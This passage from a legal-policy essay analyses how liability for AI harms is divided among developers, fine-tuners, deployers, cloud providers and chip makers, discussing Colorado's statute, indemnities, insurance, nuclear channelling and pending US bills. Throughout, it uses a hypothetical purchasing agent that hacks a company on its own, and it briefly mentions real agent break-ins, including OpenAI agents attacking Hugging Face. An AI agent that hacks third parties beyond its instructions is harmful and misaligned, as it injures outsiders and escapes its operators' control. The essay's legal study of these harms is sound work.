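This is some evidence, though not strong, that jurors don't routinely rig their findings to get a victim paid. Each rule was tested on few participants, many started far from the threshold, and none deliberated with other jurors or heard from lawyers. The study also treated the model's developer and the company deploying it as one party, on the view that they can settle their shares by contract, so it didn't test how jurors would choose between a developer and a fine-tuner.

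Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users that carelessly deploy or use generative AI, and note that Nevada and Oregon already make similar exceptions for toxic pollution. They acknowledge that this wouldn't help when the AI's blame shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers.

### Colorado's rule for developers and deployers

Colorado has legislated how courts divide fault along the AI supply chain, but only in discrimination cases. The state's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) replaces its 2024 AI law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about people in areas such as jobs, housing, lending and health care. When someone sues over such a decision under the state's discrimination law, the court must assign developers and deployers their relative shares of fault.

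The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, in *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, describes this as allocation rather than joint and several liability. But the statute creates no joint liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law", so a plaintiff could still argue that an older rule makes the defendants jointly liable.

A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system for a purpose that the developer intended, advertised, documented or contracted for. If an employer used an interview-scheduling tool to reject applicants, and the tool's developer had never suggested this, only the employer would be liable. A deployer can't avoid liability by arguing that the software made the decision.

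The statute's definition of a developer includes anyone who designs or markets a component for use in such a system, and anyone who deliberately changes a system's use so that the law applies to it. It excludes component makers who had no actual knowledge that someone else built their component into such a system. It also excludes the original developer if an unaffiliated company changed the system's intended use. This exclusion resembles a substantial modification defence. The statute lists web hosting, data storage and networking among the technologies it doesn't cover, which should protect many cloud services.

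The company injured by the purchasing agent couldn't use any of this, since nobody made a decision about a person's job or loan. But a similar rule for hacking might leave it worse off, because the original developer could argue that the fine-tuner changed the model's intended use by turning a general model into a purchasing agent. If the developer were no longer liable and its 30 percent share passed to the other three in proportion, the company would recover about $19 million under several liability, compared with $26 million before.

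Developers and deployers must also keep records for at least three years, including which version of the system they used and what changed. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, but the records should help plaintiffs in discrimination suits too.

Colorado adopted its detailed rules on 19 November, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). Elon Musk's xAI is challenging the law in federal court and has 28 days from that date to ask the court to block it. Under an existing order, the attorney general can't enforce the law until 14 days after the judge rules on that request (Moore & Van Allen, *Colorado ADMT Act Update*, 2026).

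### Contracts that move the loss afterwards

Once the jury has set the percentages, an indemnity (a promise to reimburse someone else's losses) can shift the cost from one company to another. If the deployer had indemnified the tool provider, the provider could pass on the $8 million it owes under several liability, raising the deployer's total from $4 million to $12 million. If the deployer had only $9 million, the provider would have to cover the remaining $3 million. Many courts also require very clear wording before they will make one company pay for another's carelessness.

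Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires the licensee to indemnify Meta against other people's claims about the licensee's use or distribution of the model. The Apache 2.0 licence, which many other open models use, contains no such general promise, but it disclaims warranties and its contributors' liability to the licensee for damages. With a Llama-style indemnity, the developer could pass its $12 million bill to the fine-tuner, but it would recover very little because the fine-tuner has run out of money.

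Liability caps in cloud and software contracts commonly limit what a customer can recover from its supplier to the fees it paid over the previous year. If the deployer had paid the fine-tuner $60,000 that year, it might recover only that much towards its $4 million. Whether a cap also limits a claim for contribution between two defendants depends on its wording, because that claim comes from their shared liability to the victim, not from the contract.

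Use policies work less directly. A supplier that bans hacking can close the account of a customer that breaks the ban, and in many contracts the customer must then also indemnify the supplier. A customer that deployed an agent might reply that it didn't break the ban because the agent did the hacking on its own. Clauses that make customers responsible for all activity on their accounts are meant to defeat this argument. But a ban on hacking by agents is also evidence that the supplier foresaw it, which may help a plaintiff.

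Colorado's AI statute doesn't cover a general chatbot if its use policy forbids using its output for decisions about jobs, loans and the like, and nobody markets or sets it up for them. Colorado also voids any indemnity that would cover a developer's or deployer's own part in unlawful discrimination, except for a developer that supplied the required documentation and whose customer used the system in an unintended way. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that these liability rules may push companies to keep doing the risk assessments that the legislature dropped from the earlier law.

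### Insurance

Colorado's ban on indemnities does not apply to insurance, which may be the only large source of money for a small fine-tuner. If a policy paid $10 million on top of the fine-tuner's own $2 million, the injured company would recover $36 million under several liability instead of $26 million. Under joint liability, the shortfall left to the other three defendants would fall from $14 million to $4 million.

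But insurers have begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording that many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies mainly cover bodily injury and damage to physical property, and their standard wording doesn't count electronic data as physical property. So the exclusion would matter a great deal to a family suing over a chatbot, but probably very little to the company that lost $40 million to a hack. It matters more to that company whether the fine-tuner has cyber or professional liability cover, and whether that policy also excludes AI.

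A company that builds agents from other firms' parts should check for gaps between its contracts and its insurance. It may have promised to indemnify a tool provider for whatever its agent does, while its insurance policy excludes both AI-related claims and liabilities assumed by contract. The company would then owe the whole amount itself, and the tool provider could collect from it only what it could pay.

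The injured company may have its own cyber insurance. If the insurer pays the claim, it can usually take over the company's rights against the suppliers, and it is likely to have more money and patience than the company for a long lawsuit against several defendants.

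## Which companies should bear the cost

Contracts and insurance only move a loss after a court has decided who owes it. A legislature, or a judge facing a new kind of claim, can change that decision in advance by asking which rule would prevent the most harm without stopping useful work. One answer is to extend liability to the suppliers behind an AI system. Another is to hold only the frontier developer liable, roughly as nuclear law holds only the plant's operator liable.

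### Charging whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply

Many tort scholars think that a loss should fall on the least-cost avoider, the party that could have prevented it most cheaply. On this view, damages should push companies to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. Often only one company needs to take a given precaution, so the law should put the pressure on whichever company can do it for the least money, sometimes a supplier.

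For example, suppose 5,000 businesses build agents with the payment tool that has no transfer limit. The provider could add an adjustable limit for $200,000, or $40 per customer. If every customer had to build its own for $1,000, the same protection would cost $5 million, and many customers wouldn't bother. They could ask the provider to add the limit, but they have little reason to insist if the losses mostly fall on strangers.

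The main objection is that people disagree about who the least-cost avoider is. Curl and Rozenshtein imagine a user who relies on plausible but false medical information from an AI system. The developer could have trained the model to be more careful about medicine, the deployer could have added a warning, a platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Nobody knows which of these would have been cheapest or worked best, and some people would say that who ought to have acted matters more than cost.

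A court can avoid some of this difficulty by asking about one missing precaution instead of ranking every company in the chain. As rough starting points, Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that developers and deployers are probably best placed to guard against unpredictable failures, such as made-up answers, and that deliberate misuse is a reason to hold the user responsible. They also suggest that joint and several liability across the whole production chain may be appropriate for material that is harmful in any context, such as child sexual abuse images.

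The least-cost avoider argument is fairly good for some claims against tool providers, but it is an equally good argument against holding other suppliers liable. A chip maker, for example, has almost no cheap precaution that would have stopped the purchasing agent.

### Fine-tuners with too little to lose

A company that can't pay a judgment has less reason to avoid one. Economists call such a company judgment-proof, and the fine-tuner in the purchasing-agent example is nearly so, since it could pay only $2 million.

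Suppose a fine-tuner has $2 million in assets, and there is a 1 percent chance that its agent will cause a $40 million loss. Thorough safety tests would cost $100,000 and cut that chance to 0.2 percent. The tests would prevent an expected $320,000 of harm, so somebody should run them. But if the fine-tuner skips them, it can lose only its $2 million, an expected cost of $20,000. The tests would pay for themselves only if the firm had at least $12.5 million to lose.

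Advocates of supplier liability conclude that the law should hold a richer company liable, which would then insist on the tests. A developer that hosts the fine-tuning could refuse to run the agent until it had passed, or a tool provider could ask for the results before giving the agent access to payments. Even if this checking added $50,000, the tests would still be worth their cost.

The argument applies only to suppliers that have some influence over the fine-tuner as well as the money to pay. This responds to the obvious objection that having money isn't a reason to pay for someone else's mistake, and it excludes many suppliers. The developer of a downloaded model can't make the fine-tuner do anything after the download, and a chip maker may never have heard of the fine-tuner.

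A legislature could instead require fine-tuners to carry insurance, as most states require of drivers. An insurer would probably want to see test results before selling a policy, so it would do the checking that supplier liability is meant to encourage. This would be hard now because insurers are adding exclusions for AI. The requirement would also price out some small firms, although a firm that can't afford to insure a dangerous agent perhaps shouldn't sell it.

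If a disaster is big enough, no company in the chain could pay all the damages. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a newsletter essay, argues that liability on its own gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend to disregard costs that extreme. If that is right, making a cloud company liable as well as a developer would provide more money to compensate victims but do little to prevent the worst outcomes.

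### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

A gatekeeper is a company that can stop someone else's wrongdoing by refusing a service the wrongdoer needs. Cloud companies seem to fit. They can cut off a customer in real time, which Curl and Rozenshtein compare to a bank freezing an account. There are few large ones, and the biggest are American, so American courts can reach them. The people who misuse AI may be anonymous or live in a hostile country, where a judgment against them can't be enforced. If the wrongdoers can't be made to pay, the argument goes, the law should give the gatekeeper a reason to stop them.

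However, a gatekeeper that fears lawsuits will also turn away innocent customers. Suppose a cloud company earns $20,000 a year from a typical business customer and receives a complaint that the customer's agent is hacking somebody. Only one in 100 such complaints is true, but a true one means a $40 million loss. If the cloud company must pay for every attack it fails to stop after a complaint, ignoring the complaint has an expected cost of $400,000. The company would therefore close the account without investigating, and 99 innocent businesses would lose their servers for every guilty one.

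The law could instead require a reasonable response to a complaint, rather than making the company pay whenever it guesses wrong. A company that investigated promptly and found nothing would then owe nothing, even if the customer turned out to be a criminal. Investigating 100 complaints for $1,000 each would cost $100,000 and might prevent $40 million of damage. I expect most judges would prefer this rule because it is close to ordinary negligence, but it depends on courts accepting that cloud companies owe any duty to strangers.

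Curl and Rozenshtein warn that developers who face heavy compliance demands may move to less regulated cloud companies in other countries, and that governments may build their own cloud industries to escape American oversight. Moving would be inconvenient for lawful businesses, whose data and staff are in the United States, so criminals would probably move first. A strict rule might therefore raise costs for honest customers while the dangerous ones went elsewhere.

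A modest duty to answer complaints probably wouldn't drive many customers abroad, because honest customers would lose little and might prefer a cloud company that deals with hackers quickly.

### Why rules far upstream are blunt

Curl and Rozenshtein's working paper, published by the Institute for Law & AI, is mostly about regulation, but its main objection also applies to damages. The further a company is from the harm, the less it knows about how its product is used. The same capability can write phishing emails or ordinary marketing, and a model's knowledge of virology could help to make a weapon or a vaccine. A deployer can often tell the difference but a chip maker can't, so limits on chips hold back medical research and climate modelling as much as surveillance or weapons.

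A chip maker that had to pay for AI accidents could respond only by selling fewer chips, raising its prices, or refusing whole groups of buyers, none of which would make a particular agent safer.

Someone who cares more about compensation than prevention might welcome the higher prices. If victims had $1 billion of losses a year that nobody else could pay, and chip sales came to $500 billion, a surcharge of 0.2 percent would cover them. The companies that benefit from AI would share the cost of its accidents. But careful and careless companies would pay the same surcharge, and victims would still have to sue. A government fund paid for by a small tax on chips would compensate them without years of litigation over proximate cause.

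Rules for upstream companies make more sense when anyone can recognise the harm without context, or when the law can't reach anyone further down the chain. These cases are mostly matters for export controls and regulators. In a damages claim for a particular break-in, there is usually a deployer or fine-tuner to sue, and both know far more about the agent than the chip maker does.

### When each company relies on the others

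Adding defendants can also weaken each one's incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer and the fine-tuner could each spend $150,000 to halve a 1 percent chance of a $40 million loss. Either precaution alone would prevent $200,000 of expected harm, so it is worth taking. But if both companies were strictly liable and split every loss equally, a company that took the precaution would save only $100,000, so neither would take it.

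Negligence mostly avoids this problem because a careful company owes nothing. If both companies are careless, each bears half of an expected $400,000 loss. Either one can avoid its $200,000 share by spending $150,000 on the precaution, so it is better off doing so whatever the other does.

This works less well when there are many defendants. If five careless companies shared the same loss equally, each would expect to pay $80,000, and none would want to spend $150,000 on precautions if it expected the other four to stay careless. The approach also assumes that courts can recognise reasonable care. They have little experience with AI suppliers, and a company that doesn't know what a jury will expect may do too little or far too much.

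This argument is stronger against sharing strict liability widely than against suing suppliers for their own carelessness. It has some force against the European Union's strict liability rules for component makers, though those rules apply only when the component itself is defective.

### How nuclear law protects suppliers

Nuclear law deals with a long supply chain by making one company answer for everything. Under international conventions that countries adopted in Paris in 1960 and Vienna in 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant owes damages to the victims of an accident there, even if another company's faulty valve caused it. Lawyers call this channelling. The operator is liable without proof of carelessness and must carry insurance, and in return a country may limit how much it owes. It can recover the money from the valve's maker only if their contract expressly allows it. (There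 is an exception for people who cause the damage on purpose.)

The United States reaches a similar result under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Victims can still sue a supplier, but the operator's financial protection covers anyone a court holds liable. Each large plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If damages exceeded that amount, the owners of all the large reactors in the country would have to contribute, bringing the total available to roughly $16 billion.

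Channelling has three practical advantages. Victims don't need to find out which part failed. Insurers can write one large policy. Otherwise, five suppliers might each need cover for the same accident, tying up five times as much of the insurers' capital. Companies are also willing to sell parts. Reactor manufacturers told Congress in the 1950s that they wouldn't risk their whole business on a single accident.

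In 2010, India gave nuclear plant operators a right to recover from the suppliers of defective equipment. Foreign reactor makers largely stayed away, and India dropped the provision when it rewrote its nuclear law in December 2025.

The argument for using the same system for AI would be that there are only a few frontier developers, they have the most influence over what a model does, and they can pay damages or buy insurance more easily than most companies in the chain. Making only them pay would let the other companies operate without worrying about liability.

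### Why AI is different

Nuclear law makes the company that runs the plant pay, not the company that designed the reactor. The deployer runs the purchasing agent, so a literal copy of nuclear law would put the $40 million loss on the deployer. The developer is more like the reactor's designer. The comparison works much better when the developer also operates the model, as OpenAI did when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

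Governments also license nuclear plants, inspect them and set quality standards for important parts, so a supplier that can't be sued still has somebody checking its work. No regulator does this for connectors or cloud companies. A cloud company that knew it could never be liable would have little legal reason to read complaints about its customers promptly.

Finally, nuclear accidents are rare and fairly easy to recognise. AI harms range from a wiped laptop to, conceivably, a pandemic, and they usually involve human choices as well as the model's behaviour. A rule that sent all AI claims to the developer would cause many disputes over which claims qualified.

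A legislature could answer the last point by channelling liability only for catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a model state bill that comes fairly close, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). It would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, which includes at least 100 deaths, serious injury to 500 people, more than $1 billion of property damage in a year, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Frontier developers that contributed to the same model would be jointly and severally liable. A developer that released open weights would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years.

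Deployers, tool makers, and companies that supply computing power or cloud hosting would be exempt, as long as they didn't direct or materially shape the model's development. But the exemption covers only liability under the bill. A victim could still sue any of them for negligence, so the suppliers wouldn't get the protection that a valve maker has. The bill doesn't cap damages or require insurance. It would void contracts that make other companies reimburse the developer, including indemnities like the one in Meta's Llama licence.

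None of this would help the company that lost $40 million, unless the break-in had also seriously disrupted something like a power grid.

Putting the whole burden on developers would also worsen the problem Ramakrishnan describes, that liability discourages them from looking for risks. Strict liability might reduce the problem a little, because ignorance wouldn't excuse a developer from paying, and finding a flaw early could save it money. But the developer's test results could still help a victim prove that the model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan recommends independent checks, which nuclear law also uses to make up for protecting suppliers from liability.

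### Leaving it to contracts

Hyperdimensional's essay suggests that companies using AI agents commercially could divide the risks by contract, with AI systems negotiating the terms for each job. A florist might get generous protection from the developer, while a hospital might get much less. Companies that joined this arrangement would be shielded from tort claims.

This might work well between a developer and its business customers, who can protect their own interests. The injured company in the purchasing-agent example had no part in the negotiations. The essay says the contracts could include compensation for third parties, but the companies negotiating them have no reason to be generous to an outsider. Lawmakers would have to set a minimum, and they would again face the hard question of who should pay the outsider. The essay also expresses doubt that such a system could handle catastrophes,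 and mentions collective insurance, like the nuclear industry's, as a possible long-term answer.

### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act as S.2937 on 29 September 2025, according to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*. The bill would let people sue developers in federal court for careless design, poor warnings, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products.

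The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, defines a developer as anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an AI system, and counts fine-tuning as part of design. The company that built the purchasing agent would clearly be a developer. The definition of an AI system is broad enough to include a software tool that helps an agent act, so the maker of a connector might be a developer too. The bill's liability rules don't mention cloud companies or chip makers. Those companies would remain subject to state law, which the bill replaces only where the two conflict.

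A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Otherwise, the court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case on request, provided that the developer was in court and could pay. If the developer was insolvent or out of reach, the deployer might have to pay in its place. The deployer could then try to recover the money from the developer, but would probably recover little if the developer was bankrupt.

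This is an unusual solution to the judgment-proof problem because it moves liability down the supply chain instead of up. It would give a business a good reason to check whether its agent's developer had any money or insurance. But it would also make a bakery responsible for a defect it had no way to find. The bill doesn't specify what happens when there are two developers and only one is insolvent, as in the purchasing-agent example.

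It is also unclear whether the injured company could sue. The bill covers financial injury, which is a big improvement on negligence law, and its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer". But the section that creates the right to sue lists only the federal and state attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the harm came earlier, according to the sponsors' summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. Mondaq notes that this raises questions of fairness and due process. Congress hasn't passed the bill, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it if it doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

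The Vermont Legislature's *H.792* (2026) uses nearly the same definition of a developer, which includes anyone who substantially modifies a system. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) describes similar rules in Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft Trump America AI Act, which would also repeal Section 230 after two years, removing one of the cloud companies' possible defences.

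### The SAFE AI Act and the hacking bills

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which is exactly the situation of a company hacked by an agent that nobody told to hack. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name, about testing models.)

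This draft comes closer to the nuclear approach than the AI LEAD Act does, because it makes one kind of company liable and has a regulator supervise it. But a fine-tuner's changes could cause the unintended action, so the definition of a developer will matter a lot if the draft becomes a bill.

Two other proposals respond to the break-ins of 2026. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would let victims sue the developers and operators of agents over hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026) reported that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. These bills look like the injured company's best chance of compensation, as long as they cover purely financial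 losses. Neither bill targets chip makers or cloud companies.

In September, Senate negotiators were also discussing whether to require the most advanced developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Part of the proposal would stop states from enforcing some of their own laws on those risks. If such a provision also displaced state tort claims, victims could lose more than they gained.

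### Bills that shield developers

Other bills go in the opposite direction. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a frontier developer from liability for critical harms if it hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. A developer could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements. It would then not be liable for critical harms caused by ordinary carelessness, even though it is usually the company best placed to test the model. Victims would have a strong reason to look for other defendants, and a supplier hardly worth suing today might become the richest company they could still sue.

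The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers that publish details of their models, including how they fail and the instructions that shape their behaviour. Developers would have to update this information within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a flaw. Doctors and lawyers who rely on AI would remain liable to their clients, according to VentureBeat. The idea is that a professional who has been told about a model's weaknesses is the least-cost avoider. That is reasonable when a lawyer can check a citation, but less so when a model has a flaw that no doctor could notice.

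Protecting developers in return for disclosure at least addresses Ramakrishnan's concern, because a developer that hid a known flaw would lose its protection. But it might still prefer not to look for unknown flaws.

### A bill that reaches further along the chain

The Future of Life Institute has also drafted a bill for less extreme harms, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026), which would spread liability widely. It would treat frontier models as products and make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable for a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. A distributor is a company that makes a model available in the course of business, for instance by hosting it or fine-tuning it for resale. A cloud company that only rents out servers would probably not qualify, but one that offers a catalogue of ready-to-use frontier models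 would.

The developer would be treated as the manufacturer unless it proved that someone else had changed the model in a way it couldn't reasonably have foreseen, and that this change caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning wouldn't count, nor would a change that the developer should have known releasing the model would make possible. This rule would settle the dispute between New York and California over removed safeguards in favour of the victim.

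The bill also tries to stop developers from avoiding liability through ignorance. A court would consider how well the developer had tested the model, and could draw conclusions against a developer that hadn't kept its records for six years.

| Proposal | Who would pay | Effect on other suppliers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, with deployers as a fallback | Some tool providers might count as developers | Introduced in the Senate, not passed |
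| SAFE AI Act | Developers | The liability rule is aimed at developers | Discussion draft in the House |
| AI Agent Accountability Act and CLAIM Act | Developers and operators of agents | Not the target | Proposed in Congress, not passed |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Shields frontier developers that publish their safety plans | Victims have more reason to sue them | Proposed in 2026 |
| AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act | Frontier developers, without proof of fault | Exempt from the new liability, but not from existing law | Model bill, published in July 2026 |
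| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Developers, distributors and deployers together | Includes companies that host models or fine-tune them for resale | Model bill, published in July 2026 |

Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities in Congress to press for AI legislation, but thinks divided government makes the legislation's scope and timing uncertain.

### What suppliers gain from the choice

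Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has endorsed the idea that AI companies are liable when their systems go rogue, as The Indian Express reported. So have David Sacks, a White House adviser, and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden. The three rarely agree about technology companies, and they may mean different things by "AI companies". The term clearly covers OpenAI, but it is much less clear whether it covers Nvidia, which sells OpenAI processors.

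Nvidia has a good deal to gain from a rule that holds only developers liable. It would pay no damages, and people might see less need to regulate chips if they believed the courts were dealing with AI accidents. Senator Elizabeth Warren said in December that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, "may continue to claim" that the government shouldn't meaningfully regulate his business, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The rule could also hurt Nvidia, because developers that have to pay damages may have less money to spend on processors.

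The case for leaving chip makers out is strong, even when it comes from a company with an interest in the outcome. But legislators should expect each company to favour rules that spare it from liability. According to the findings in both of the Future of Life Institute's bills, frontier developers have for years used contracts to pass liability on to customers that have little ability to test the models.

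Nvidia's interest may soon become more complicated if it completes its purchase of Hugging Face, one of the main places where people download open-weight models. Under the Frontier AI Product Liability Act, a company that hosts frontier models for others in the course of business is a distributor and could have to pay a victim's entire loss.
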